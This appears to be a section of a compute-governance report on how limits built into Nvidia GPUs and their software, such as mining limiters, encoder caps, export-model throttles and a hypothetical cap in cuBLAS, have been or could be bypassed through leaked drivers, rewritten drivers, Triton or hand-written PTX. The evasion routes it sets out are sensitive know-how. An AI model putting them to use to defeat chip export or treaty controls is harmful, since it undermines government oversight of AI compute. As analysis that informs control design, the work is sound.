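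The second version of LHR was somewhat more effective than its reputation as a plain failure suggests. From late May 2021 to the end of Ethereum mining, owners of these cards could get 50% of the full mining rate for almost three months, 70% for almost nine, and the full rate for the last four. Over the whole period, an owner who always used the best available software still lost about a quarter of the card's potential output, less whatever mining a second currency brought in. Such delays also matter for AI chips, which lose much of their value within a few years, so a one-year delay uses up a good part of that value.

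### Release discipline, recognition and the driver itself

The March 2021 failure was caused by Nvidia's release process, not an attacker. Stronger signatures would not have helped because the driver was genuine. Rollback protection would not have helped at first because the driver was the newest release. Nvidia could have later blocked the driver by raising the minimum version, but only on cards whose owners agreed to install the change.

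Moving a rule from the driver into firmware leaves this risk in place. Petrie warns that a chip can keep running flawed firmware indefinitely if its owner doesn't install the fix. His list of ways an attacker could get altered firmware accepted includes stealing the manufacturer's signing key and an employee planting a back door. Hackers stole signing certificates from Nvidia in 2022, but those were for software that runs on the host, not for firmware.

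The recoveries of August 2021 and May 2022 seem to have happened because the limiter failed to recognize mining. The developers who achieved the full recovery did not explain their method, and KitGuru supposed that they were keeping it from competitors. But their software ran on Nvidia's own drivers and restored only Ethereum's algorithm, while limits on other mining algorithms stayed in force. Removing the limiter should have lifted all of those limits, so it was more likely still running.

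Billy Tallis had predicted the difficulty in a comment on Smith and Cutress's article. He wrote that a chip can easily measure whether it is running above its rated speed, but that working out what a program is meant to do is an entirely different kind of problem. He thought Nvidia would have more trouble determining when to apply a limit than making the limit secure.

Chip rules vary widely in how much they depend on recognising what a chip is running. Licence and location rules do not depend on this at all. A licence rule only requires checking whether the chip holds a valid permit, which is why Petrie expects licensing firmware to be simpler to write than the mining limiter. But a rule that allowed a chip to run AI models and forbade it to train large ones would require telling the two apart. That would be harder than Nvidia's task of detecting mining, because AI developers can rewrite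 a training program whenever they like, while miners could not change Ethereum's algorithm, which every computer in the network had to follow.

The LHR history is weaker evidence on the argument from the owner's control. Miners had a genuine driver without the limit in the first case and got past the recognition of mining workloads in the others, so none of these cases tested whether the handshake would have stopped an altered driver. Changing the driver alone could switch the limit on or off, as happened in May and October 2022, which suggests that software in the driver package controlled whether the card was slowed. But that package can also include code for the GPU's own processors, and Nvidia has not said where the decision was made.

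### Video encoders, virtual GPUs and a contract clause

Nvidia's cap on video encoding is a clearer example of a limit in the host software. Its GPUs contain a circuit that compresses video. The driver allows consumer cards only a few encodings at once, while many of the more expensive professional cards have no cap. The cap is in the closed-source user-space driver. Owners removed it by altering the compiled file, years before Nvidia published any source code, and the circuit then handled as many videos as its speed allowed. Nvidia raised the cap from two encodings to eight between 2020 and 2024, which gave owners less reason to remove it.

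Nvidia also sells software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines, simulated computers on the same server. Customers pay for a licence, and a virtual machine that cannot obtain one keeps running but slows down after a while. Nvidia offered the feature only on its professional and data-centre cards. In 2021 hobbyists showed that a modified host driver could provide it on older consumer cards, which used largely the same chips. The method did not work on Ampere-generation consumer cards, because Nvidia had by then based the feature on a hardware function that those cards do not make available.

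The third measure was purely contractual. Around the start of 2018, Nvidia added a clause to the licence for its consumer drivers that forbade their use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency work. The driver did not check whether it was running in a data centre, so the clause could restrain only firms that feared a lawsuit or the loss of Nvidia's goodwill. That probably includes most large Western cloud companies, but evidently not the Chinese firms that, as Gupta and colleagues mention, have reportedly put consumer cards into AI data centres.

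### A mining card built on the A100's design

Nvidia built the CMP 170HX, a mining card from 2021, on the same design as the A100, its leading data-centre GPU of the time. It left the memory speed intact because miners were paying for that, but cut down much of the rest. Xing tested one in 2025 to see whether discarded mining cards could relieve the shortage of AI chips that export controls had caused in China.

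The card performed 0.39 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, about one thirty-second of its theoretical speed. Changing the test programs, but not Nvidia's driver, raised this to about 6.2 trillion, or half the theoretical speed. A blogger had described the method in October 2023, roughly two years after the card came out. The limit evidently slowed one way of doing the arithmetic but not another, so this was again a failure to detect the restricted work.

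Other reductions remained in place. In 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation, the card reached about 0.19 trillion operations per second out of a theoretical 6.3 trillion, and Xing knew of no way to recover the rest. The card has 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 or 80 on an A100. When it ran a small language model, it processed prompts at only 14% to 45% of the speed Xing had extrapolated from the A100, even with the changed programs, probably because the tensor cores were unavailable. It generated text at up to 78% of the extrapolated speed, since that step depends mostly on fast memory.

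Nvidia has not published where these limits are. Xing calls them hardware-level restrictions in one place but suggests in another that some may be in the GSP. Either location would be consistent with the outcome.

### The export models

Nvidia had a stronger reason to make its limits hard to bypass when it began to sell slower data-centre GPUs in China. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed an export licence if it passed a threshold for arithmetic performance and could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that transfer rate, so a chip that Nvidia had slowed with a setting the buyer could change would still have needed a licence. But the rule took the chip's speed from the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure, so it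 required no test of whether a buyer could raise it.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. A company spokesperson told Data Center Knowledge that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (*Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*). Nvidia did not say what prevents this. HotHardware guessed in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* that the chip had an "LHR-like" lock.

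The A100 gets its 600 gigabytes per second from twelve links of 50 each, so a limit of 400 would match a chip with eight working links. Nvidia could have disabled the other four in signed firmware or by burning fuses, which are tiny connections inside the chip that cannot be restored once burned. No software could undo burned fuses, but a firmware limit would hold only as long as the signature check worked and Nvidia never released a version for the wrong model.

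The H800 was likewise a version of the H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the United States extended its restrictions to both models, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which keeps fast links but has far less arithmetic capacity. New restrictions blocked the H20 in April 2025, according to Xing. The government changed the threshold each time. The policy fell short of its aims without anyone having to defeat a lock, because the permitted chips were already useful enough.

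There is no well-documented public case of an owner restoring an A800, H800 or H20 to the speed of the chip it was based on. This is only weak evidence that limits inside the chip hold, because a Chinese laboratory that had removed them would have good reason to keep quiet. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how owners could bypass throttling on current chips.

The RTX 5090D, a consumer card that Nvidia launched in China in January 2025, is closer to the mining limiter. It has the same number of cores, clock speeds and memory as the RTX 5090, but its rated AI performance is 29% lower, at 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352 trillion, according to TechNode's *Nvidia launches China customized RTX 5090D with 29 reduction in AI performance* (2025). The reduction must therefore come from how the tensor cores run. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX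 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relayed a forum user's unconfirmed claim that the card locks itself within seconds of detecting certain workloads and will not work alongside other GPUs.

Before the launch, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* warned that a properly signed driver without the restriction might leak from Nvidia, as had happened with the mining cards. It added that this time a state would be looking for such a driver. The warning applies only if the restriction is in the driver, and Nvidia has not disclosed whether it is.

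### Miners compared with the owners of AI chips

Miners and hobbyists had modest means. A state could pay for laboratory work on the chip that would never have made sense for a card earning $5 a day, so a limit that hobbyists failed to break might not stop a state. But the miners also broke no export law and had no inspectors to fear. In CNAS's terms, they resembled open adversaries in not caring about being caught, but they lacked an open adversary's budget. So a driver limit that miners beat in a year might still restrain a large cloud company indefinitely.

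It is also unclear how hard Nvidia tried to make the limits secure. They protected revenue, and a miner who got round one had still bought a card, so the company could rationally stop at a defence that discouraged most buyers for a while. A government enforcing a treaty would presumably pay for stronger protection. News outlets are also more likely to report a broken limit than one that nobody breaks. The table is therefore not a reliable guide to how often such limits fail.

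| Limit | Layer that held it | Time until undone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum mining, first version (RTX 3060) | Driver, tied to the chip and start-up firmware by Nvidia's account | Under three weeks | Nvidia's own driver lifted it on Windows in some configurations |
| Ethereum mining, second version | As above, with a minimum driver version in the start-up firmware | About three months in part, just under a year in full | 70% of full speed, then nearly all of it |
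| Ethereum mining, third version | Not published in detail | Under five months | About 90% of full speed |
| Simultaneous video encodings | User-space driver | No firm date | Owners altered the compiled file; Nvidia later raised the cap |
| Virtual GPUs on consumer cards | Host driver; on Ampere also a hardware function | Several years, until 2021 | Undone on older cards; held on Ampere |
| Data-centre clause of 2018 | Contract only | Nothing to undo | Some Chinese firms reportedly use consumer cards in data centres |
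| Arithmetic on the CMP 170HX | Not published; probably the chip or its firmware | About two years for 32-bit | Half of 32-bit speed recovered; the 64-bit limit held |
| Link speed on the A800 and H800 | Not published | No documented case | Apparently held; the US restricted both models in 2023 |
| Arithmetic on the H20 | Not published | No documented case | Apparently held; the US restricted the model in 2025 |
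| AI performance on the RTX 5090D | Not published | No documented case | Unclear |

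## Drivers written without the vendor

An owner who wants to escape a check in Nvidia's host software can edit that software or replace it with a driver that never contained the check. Replacement is also the best test of the premise that a GPU runs well-formed commands from any sender. Several groups outside Nvidia have written working drivers for its GPUs, so the premise holds at least for the chips they covered. Nouveau, the oldest of these projects, replaced Nvidia's host software, but its developers then spent nine years unable to run new cards at full speed because they lacked one piece of signed firmware that they could not write themselves.

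### How outsiders reconstruct a driver

The conference talk *REclock* (Spliet, 2014) gives the example of a request to draw a red triangle, which reaches the GPU as rows of ones and zeros. Nvidia did not publish what these numbers meant, but anyone who owns the computer can record them.

In principle, the rest is a long series of small experiments. The engineer runs Nvidia's driver on a simple request, records what it sends, changes one detail, such as the colour of the triangle, and records again. The numbers that changed probably stand for the colour. To test the guess, the engineer sends the GPU a handwritten command and checks the result. After enough rounds, the notes explain what the GPU's commands mean, and a programmer can use them to write a new driver without copying Nvidia's code. Yan and colleagues did much the same when they recorded CUDA's commands, but they had to guess less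 because Nvidia had by then published part of the format.

Some driver functions require more than knowing what each command means. One is reclocking, in which the driver raises the GPU's clock speed from the low, safe speed it starts at. The memory on the chip in Spliet's talk started at 405 MHz and could run at 790 MHz. To reach the higher speed, the driver must change voltages and memory settings in the right order while the chip is running.

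### Nouveau and the missing signature

Nouveau consists of a kernel driver for Linux and matching user-space drivers in Mesa, an open-source collection of graphics drivers. By 2018 it had been in development for more than a decade, according to Phoronix's *The NVIDIA vs. Open-Source Nouveau Linux Driver Benchmarks For Summer 2018* (2018). Volunteers did much of the work, alongside a few paid engineers. The Linux company Red Hat employed the maintainer, Ben Skeggs, and hired another well-known contributor, Karol Herbst, at the end of 2017.

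Herbst and Peres reported in 2017 that the driver scored 98.6% on the required tests for OpenGL 4.5, a standard interface for graphics programs, on Nvidia's Kepler generation of 2012. Kepler cards needed no closed firmware to start, and users could set them to full clock speed by hand.

Nvidia began to require signed firmware in 2014, with the second Maxwell generation, according to *nouveau*, a slide history by the Red Hat engineer Airlie. Nouveau's developers could still write their own firmware, but the chip no longer gave unsigned code the access it needed. Even for accelerated 3D graphics, they had to wait "the better part of two years" for Nvidia's signed files, according to Phoronix's *That Was Fast*. Less than 24 hours after the files appeared, Skeggs had a 3D shooter running on one of the cards, Phoronix's *Nouveau Developers Already Got 3D Games Running On Maxwell GPUs* reported.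 So most of the delay came from waiting for signed firmware, and very little from work on the host driver.

Those files did not include firmware for power management. Without it, the open driver could not control the fans or raise the clock speed, so the cards ran only at their startup speed. Herbst and Peres described the same gap on the next generation, Pascal.

Phoronix measured the effect in June 2018 by running each card in the same computer, once with Nouveau and once with Nvidia's driver. It posted the full results as *Nouveau Summer 2018 vs. NVIDIA Linux Performance* (2018). The table gives frames per second with Nouveau and with Nvidia's driver, and Nouveau's result as a share of Nvidia's.

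| Game | GTX 780 Ti (Kepler, no signature needed) | GTX 750 Ti (first Maxwell, no signature needed) | GTX 980 Ti (second Maxwell, signature needed) | GTX 1080 Ti (Pascal, signature needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 322 / 343 (94%) | 127 / 156 (82%) | 83 / 390 (21%) | 67 / 485 (14%) |
| Portal | 327 / 459 (71%) | 103 / 152 (68%) | 70 / 562 (12%) | 56 / 956 (6%) |
| OpenArena | 340 / 535 (64%) | 137 / 260 (53%) | 147 / 566 (26%) | 131 / 656 (20%) |
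| BioShock Infinite | 61 / 207 (30%) | 38 / 92 (41%) | 21 / 218 (10%) | 23 / 237 (10%) |

The GTX 1080 Ti was the fastest of these cards in all four games with Nvidia's driver, but with Nouveau it was slower in every game than the GTX 750 Ti, an entry-level card three years older.

### A host control and a firmware control on the same hardware

The GTX 750 Ti and the GTX 980 Ti, both from the Maxwell family, offer the cleanest comparison available between a control on the host and a control in firmware, because so little else differed. The same developers wrote the Nouveau driver for both cards by the same methods, and Phoronix tested both in one machine. Nouveau reached 41% to 82% of the speed of Nvidia's driver on the GTX 750 Ti, which did not require signed firmware, but only 10% to 26% on the GTX 980 Ti, which did. The shortfall on the older cards came from ordinary weaknesses in Nouveau,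 which did badly in BioShock Infinite even at full clock speed.

The barrier has also lasted. Nouveau has faced the signature requirement since 2014, whereas miners recovered nearly all of their cards' performance within a year of the second mining limit. Nouveau's status page gives "little hope" of reclocking on second-generation Maxwell, most Pascal chips and the GV100, because Nvidia would have to sign the firmware. The problem affects data centres as well as gamers, since the GV100 is the chip in the V100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2017. Ekstrand (2025), in *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, likewise describes most cards of these generations as "stuck forever" at their starting speed.

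Nouveau's developers worked under constraints that a smuggler would not share. They wanted a driver that Linux distributors could ship, and Herbst and Peres complained that Nvidia's signed firmware was publicly accessible but not redistributable. An owner who ignores licence terms can take the firmware from Nvidia's driver package, and the chip will run it because the signature is genuine. The signature requirement would still hinder a smuggler who wanted to run different firmware. The project also lacked the laboratory and budget that a state could bring to an attack on the chip itself.

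The missing firmware slowed the GPUs but didn't stop them, so this control fell between failing open and failing closed. Slowing the GPUs might be enough for some chip rules, because an owner whose 10,000 GPUs run at a tenth of their speed has roughly the computing power of 1,000 and still pays to house all 10,000.

### Full speed, with Nvidia's firmware

Nine years after the requirement began, newer cards still ran slowly on Nouveau. Larabel (2023), in *Initial Benchmarks Of The "NVK" Open-Source NVIDIA Vulkan Driver*, tested three cards from the RTX 20 and 30 series that August. In the raw figures, which Larabel posted as *NVK Vulkan*, an RTX 3070 Ti performed 71 billion operations per second with the open drivers and 11,643 billion with Nvidia's. It ran Quake II at 48 frames per second with the open drivers, compared with 3,292 with Nvidia's.

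Clock speed alone cannot explain a gap of more than 160 times. The test also used NVK, a user-space driver that was still immature. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports that a new compiler for NVK, finished a few months later, raised the frame rate from 20 to over 1,000. The 2018 results are therefore much better evidence of the performance lost to the missing firmware.

In November 2023, Linux 6.7 added support for Nvidia's GSP firmware to Nouveau. Nouveau could then run GPUs at full speed, as Nvidia's own driver does, according to Corbet's summary of a talk by Airlie. Nvidia had moved power management into firmware that it allowed Linux distributors to ship, and Nouveau could use that firmware. Nobody outside Nvidia had written the power-management code or defeated the signature. At first, the support was on by default only for the RTX 40 generation, did not recover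 from faults and could not read the card's sensors.

There are few later measurements. Universal Blue's *Driver Improvements in Testing*, a notice from the makers of a Linux distribution, estimated that switching to NVK reduces performance by about 40%. That would leave about 60%, compared with 6% to 26% on the affected cards in 2018, but the estimate is rough and applies to different hardware. Phoronix's *For At Least One Game, Mesa's NVK Driver Can Outperform NVIDIA's Proprietary* reported that a light game ran faster on NVK, but expected Nvidia's driver to stay well ahead in demanding games.

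Nouveau can drive RTX 20 and 30 cards slowly without the GSP firmware, but it cannot drive RTX 40 and later cards without it, as Phoronix noted when the files were published. This makes the firmware an attractive place for a government to put a chip rule, because the rule would reach users of the open driver along with everyone else.

However, it would reach them late. The firmware has no stable interface, many of its calls are undocumented, and a new version can require changes throughout the driver. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reported that the code worked with the firmware from one driver series, R535. Each GPU also needs two files of 20 to 30 megabytes, and Linux has to carry every version it might use, so Nouveau's developers have to limit updates. Their users may run old firmware for years without meaning to evade a rule.

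### NVK and Nova

NVK is a modern user-space driver for Nouveau that implements Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and general computing. Faith Ekstrand, of the software consultancy Collabora, has led the work with help from other Mesa contributors. NVK joined Mesa in 2023, passed the official Vulkan 1.0 tests by December of that year, and passed the 1.4 tests a year later. It gained support for Blackwell cards in August 2025.

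A small team managed this in a few years partly because it could build on Nouveau's accumulated knowledge of the hardware and on shared kernel code. According to Corbet, Nouveau manages GPU memory addresses with a component that Intel's new driver and a driver for Arm's GPUs also use. Supporting each new Nvidia generation can still take up to a year after launch, according to Mesa's *NVK* documentation, because developers have to obtain the hardware and wait for information from Nvidia.

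NVK trails Nvidia's own driver in 2026 but is catching up. In a May comparison, Phoronix still considered Nvidia's software the best choice for workstations, according to a summary in *Nouveau vs. NVIDIA R595 Linux Driver For Workstation Graphics Performance* (LinuxBot, 2026). In July, Phoronix's *NVK Vulkan Performance Improving With Mesa 26.2 Against NVIDIA Proprietary Driver* reported gains for NVK with every release.

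That summer, NVK also gained experimental support for DLSS, Nvidia's technique for enlarging game images with a neural network. *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support* (James, 2026) describes how NVK does this by importing GPU code that Nvidia had already compiled for CUDA. This smaller development may matter more for AI chips, because an owner who replaces the user-space driver may be able to keep using some of Nvidia's compiled GPU routines. However, enlarging an image is a much smaller task than training a model, and the method works only if Nvidia has supplied code that suits the GPU.

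Nova is a new kernel driver written in the programming language Rust and intended to succeed Nouveau on GPUs with a GSP. In his 2023 talk, Airlie suggested a Rust rewrite to cope with the constant changes in Nvidia's firmware interface. Nova is only partly independent of Nvidia, because Red Hat engineers began it but Nvidia engineers now contribute heavily. This is why 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), a Chinese news report, calls it Nvidia's driver while others call it a community project.

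In August 2026, Nova received code for Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that matter most for AI. Ježek's *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3* reported that further updates were on their way into Linux 7.3. Nova is not yet a replacement for Nvidia's driver in daily use, and it is too early to compare their speeds. Nova leaves most management of the GPU to the signed GSP firmware, so the part of the driver that runs on the host is comparatively small.

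### CUDA programs without Nvidia's driver

Nouveau and NVK grew out of graphics, but two other projects aimed directly at computing. In 2012, Shinpei Kato and three colleagues presented Gdev, a research prototype that included its own open-source CUDA runtime and could run on top of Nouveau. They wanted the operating system to share a GPU among programs, as it does a processor, and in their tests Gdev's basic performance was comparable to that of Nvidia's closed software. Gdev was built for GPUs that predated the signature requirement, so it never faced the barrier that held Nouveau back.

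The neural-network framework tinygrad, from a small American company, has its own driver for recent Nvidia GPUs. The driver builds the GPU's commands without calling CUDA's libraries or user-space driver, and it can also run without Nvidia's kernel module. In that mode it replaces all of Nvidia's host driver for machine learning, but like Nouveau it still has to load Nvidia's signed GSP firmware, which runs inside the chip.

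### A kernel module made with AI

AI has made it much easier to reverse engineer a program's source code from the finished software. By October 2026, hobbyists were using it to do this for commercial video games, a task that had previously taken volunteer teams years, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explains that games suit AI agents because software can automatically compare the rebuilt program with the original, so an agent can keep trying until the two match.

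The same has now happened with a GPU driver. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (December 2026) described a replacement for Nvidia's main kernel module, produced through AI-assisted reverse engineering. Gerke's *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen* names the developer as Eric Hartford. According to the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu (2026), he used Anthropic's model Claude to decode the calls that Nvidia's driver makes.

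The module leaves Nvidia's closed user-space driver and libraries in place, so existing software, including PyTorch and NCCL (Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs), runs unchanged. It removes several limits that Nvidia had placed in host software, including those on direct transfers between consumer cards and on simultaneous video encodings. In the developer's tests, it ran at 95% to 123% of the speed of Nvidia's driver.

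Nvidia's published source cannot account for all of this. The module covers nine GPU generations, from Maxwell to Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and Nvidia has published the source of its own kernel modules for the newer ones. But the developers have tested mostly on the V100, a Volta card, and Nvidia never opened a kernel module for Volta. On that card at least, AI helped replace a component whose source Nvidia had kept closed.

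The V100 results are also relevant to the signature barrier. Nouveau is unlikely to be able to reclock this GPU, but the new module raises its memory clock and increases memory bandwidth by 26%, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. The module most likely uses Nvidia's own signed firmware, which owners can already get with Nvidia's driver. In that case, the signature requirement would still be effective. If the module changes the clock without that firmware, the protection on Volta was weaker than Nouveau's developers believed. Neither Linuxiac nor Ferreira establishes which explanation is correct.

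The time and money that went into the module are not public, so it is hard to say how much AI reduced the cost. A comparison with Nouveau's years of work would overstate AI's contribution, because Nouveau also had to supply a user-space driver, while Hartford could keep Nvidia's. But as with a video game, an agent can test its copy of a kernel module against the original, in this case by running the same CUDA program on both and comparing the results. Cheaper reverse engineering reduces the one-off cost of removing a check on the host. It doesn't help nearly as much against a signature, though AI may help an attacker find a programming flaw in firmware that Nvidia has already signed.

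### From one machine to a cluster

Most of these drivers were used for games or on single computers, and training a large model requires much more of a driver. Thousands of GPUs have to exchange data for weeks, over NVLink inside a server and a fast network between servers. If one GPU fails, the driver has to report the fault and help restore the machine, or the whole job may stop. When Nouveau first gained GSP support, it lacked fault handling and working sensors, and Airlie said at the time that it needed more work before it could run computing applications.

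Hartford's module comes closer. Besides supporting NCCL, it lets other devices, such as network cards, access GPU memory directly, which clusters use to avoid copying data through the host. But Linuxiac calls the module experimental, and its developers have tested it much more thoroughly on some GPU generations than on others. A firm with a billion dollars' worth of chips would probably not trust it with a long training run.

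Such a firm would have little reason to write its own driver, because it could edit Nvidia's open modules instead and keep everything else that makes the driver reliable. Writing a driver from scratch would make sense only if Nvidia closed its source again and the old copies stopped working with new chips. Even then, the signed firmware would be the harder problem, because every project that runs recent GPUs at full speed still has to load Nvidia's firmware.

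## Other compilers, libraries and chips

Hartford's module and tinygrad's driver replace the software that controls the GPU. Escaping a rule in one of Nvidia's compute libraries takes much less work, because a program can use a different library. The alternatives often grouped together as CUDA replacements do different jobs. Triton and hand-written GPU code replace Nvidia's libraries on Nvidia's own chips. ROCm is AMD's software for AMD's chips, and HIP, SCALE and ZLUDA move CUDA programs to other companies' chips.

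### A cap inside cuBLAS

Suppose a government limits how much training a chip owner may do, and Nvidia enforces the limit in cuBLAS by blocking any multiplication of matrices with more than 8,192 rows or columns. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> operations, so the largest permitted multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion, while multiplying matrices with 16,384 rows takes about 8.8 trillion.

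A program can get around this version of the cap by splitting a large multiplication into smaller ones. Eight multiplications of 8,192-row blocks do the same work as one multiplication with 16,384 rows, and the blocks are still large enough to keep a GPU busy. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to count operations across calls and stop a program that exceeded a quota. The discussion below assumes that it does.

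The cap then reaches most ordinary AI programs, because PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS for large matrices. Switching to another framework makes no difference if it also calls cuBLAS. Older copies of the library are a bigger problem. Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2025) lists cuBLAS among the files that developers may ship inside their own applications, so copies from before the rule would be on disks all over the world. These copies usually lack routines tuned for later GPUs, so they would become less useful for avoiding the cap as owners bought new chips. Newly written code that does the same job as cuBLAS could be tuned for those chips.

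### From a Triton program to machine code

Triton is an open-source language and compiler for writing GPU routines in a form of Python. GPU programmers call these routines kernels, which have nothing to do with the operating system's kernel. The programmer describes what to do with a block of data, called a tile, and the compiler works out how to divide the job among threads and memory. A post on the PyTorch blog follows a short routine that adds two lists of numbers through the compiler. On an Nvidia GPU, the steps are:

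1. Triton reads the Python function and turns it into Triton-IR, an intermediate code that describes operations on tiles and does not depend on any particular chip.
2. It converts this to Triton-GPU IR, which adds details of the chip, such as how groups of threads share the data.
3. It converts the result to LLVM-IR, the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project.
4. LLVM-IR becomes PTX, Nvidia's own intermediate code, which sets out what each thread does.
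5. Nvidia's assembler turns the PTX into machine code for the GPU in the server.
6. Triton asks Nvidia's user-space driver to load the machine code and start it, as a Chinese teaching text from AII-SDU explains.

Triton's compiler is open source up to PTX, and the last two steps use Nvidia's closed software. A matrix multiplication written in Triton does not call cuBLAS, so the cap does not affect it. A check in the user-space driver or the kernel module would still apply, because Triton needs both.

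Nvidia could respond by moving the cap into its assembler or driver, but it would face the same difficulty as with mining. Those components receive instructions that are not labeled as a matrix multiplication. The assembler can detect that a program uses the tensor cores, but it often can't determine how large the matrices will be, because the program may supply their size only when it runs. Code compiled before the rule would also keep working. Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs* describes tools that let a program compile PTX in advance and load the machine code later, and Triton keeps finished machine code on disk, according to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025).

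In January 2026, Nvidia described another route in *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*. Triton hands its program to CUDA Tile IR, a newer intermediate code from Nvidia that keeps operations on whole tiles instead of breaking them into threads. A compiler that receives whole tiles could probably recognise a matrix multiplication more easily than one that receives PTX. But users can choose between the two routes for each routine, so an owner wanting to avoid a check in the Tile IR compiler could stay with PTX.

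### How much speed an owner gives up

Avoiding cuBLAS slows matrix multiplication, since Nvidia's engineers have tuned the library for years. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes an AI agent that optimises GPU routines, reports that Triton routinely reaches 80% to 95% of cuBLAS's throughput, so the same multiplications take about 5% to 25% longer. For an owner with 10,000 GPUs, that is like losing 500 to 2,000 of them during this part of the work, which is a serious expense but does not prevent training.

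The loss may be greater on newer chips. *TileBench* (2026) compared Triton with cuTile, Nvidia's tile-programming language, on the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. In matrix multiplication, the tensor cores were active for 79% to 81% of clock cycles with cuTile but only 52% to 69% with Triton. The Triton version worked on smaller tiles and had to load about twice as much data, 21.5 gigabytes instead of 10.7. If speed is proportional to the share of active cycles, Triton ran at roughly two-thirds to seven-eighths of the speed of cuTile.

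Code written in Triton has already matched AMD's own library on AMD chips. *tritonBLAS* (2025) presents a matrix library that was on average 3% faster than PyTorch's standard multiplication, which used AMD's tuned routines, on the MI300X, a data-centre GPU from 2023. It did worse on some matrix shapes because Triton only allows tiles whose sides are powers of two. Triton also runs on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, where its matrix multiplications reached over 80% of the hardware's limit and performed about as well as code hand-tuned by experts, according to *Triton for MTIA* (2026).

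Triton routines vary in performance, and *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) notes that they still need hand-tuning for particular jobs. But PyTorch installs Triton by default and uses it to compile models, so many owners who might want to avoid cuBLAS already have an alternative on their servers.

### Writing PTX directly

Programmers who want more speed than Triton offers can write PTX themselves. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepGEMM, a matrix multiplication library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses PTX instructions that exist only for Hopper GPUs. DeepSeek wrote the library for speed, but it means that a leading laboratory in China, the main target of US export controls, already has a substitute for the part of cuBLAS that the hypothetical cap would restrict.

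Writing such code used to require rare expertise. Costa and colleagues, at Stanford University and EPFL in Switzerland, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write it. The model received a Triton routine, the sizes of its inputs and the target GPU, and wrote PTX without using Triton's compiler. A test program assembled each attempt, ran it on inputs chosen to provoke rounding errors and overflow, and timed it. The model kept using the results to improve its code until the budget ran out.

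The model's code ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of tuned Triton code on twelve common routines, across three generations of Nvidia GPUs (the L40S, H100 and B200). The best result among ten further routines from recent research was 3.34 times, on one that uses weights compressed to one bit each. A routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, ran 1.37 times as fast on the B200.

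In 16-bit matrix multiplication, the model only matched Triton's speed, which earlier models had not done. With the same budget, GPT-5.4 had reached 73% of Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 87% and GPT-5.6 Sol 97%. Costa and colleagues compared the code with Triton, not with Nvidia's cuBLAS library, so the AI-written code is probably still slower than cuBLAS on this task.

An error in such a routine could spoil weeks of training without anyone noticing. Costa and colleagues also tried to prove mathematically that the generated code was correct, but existing tools do not cover many of the newer instructions. When they restricted the model to instructions the tools could check, the speed advantage disappeared. An owner would have to rely on testing, as most programmers do. All of this code still passes through Nvidia's assembler and driver, so it can help an owner avoid a rule in a library but not one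 in the driver.

### COOK, a working control at the library level

A control placed in a library can work well if nobody is trying to avoid it. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti, 2024) describes one built at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, for the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer with a Volta GPU. Aircraft software needs predictable running times, but programs that share a GPU slow each other down unpredictably. In one test, some routines took up to 5.5 times as long as normal.

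COOK replaces the CUDA runtime. When a program tries to start a routine or copy data, COOK makes it wait for a lock that only one program can hold at a time. The programs need no changes. COOK intercepts fewer than 70 of the runtime's 385 functions, mainly those that start routines and copy data. It can pass the others through, but by default it fails closed within the runtime, returning an error for any function that nobody has explicitly approved.

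Lesage and colleagues tried three ways of applying the lock, and two of them kept the programs' work on the GPU fully separate. But COOK slowed a neural network for drone detection, which made 113 predictions per second when it ran alone without COOK and between 37 and 84 with it. When two copies ran at once, the rate was 49 without COOK and 25 to 32 with it.

COOK intercepts calls to the runtime rather than the driver, because the driver's interface changes more often and has poorer documentation. Its designers expected every application to go through the runtime, directly or indirectly. But Triton starts its routines through the driver, so COOK as built would not control them. Some of Nvidia's own libraries also look for the runtime in fixed places on the disk, so COOK has to take the original file's name and location.

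None of this matters much in an aircraft, where one organisation chooses all the software and wants the control to work. But an owner who did not want the control could put Nvidia's original runtime file back.

### Leaving for AMD

An owner can avoid all of Nvidia's software by buying another company's chips. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in data-centre GPUs, has its own counterpart to CUDA, called ROCm. Most of ROCm is open source, including hipBLASLt and RCCL, the equivalents of cuBLAS and NCCL. The cap in cuBLAS would have no effect on an AMD chip.

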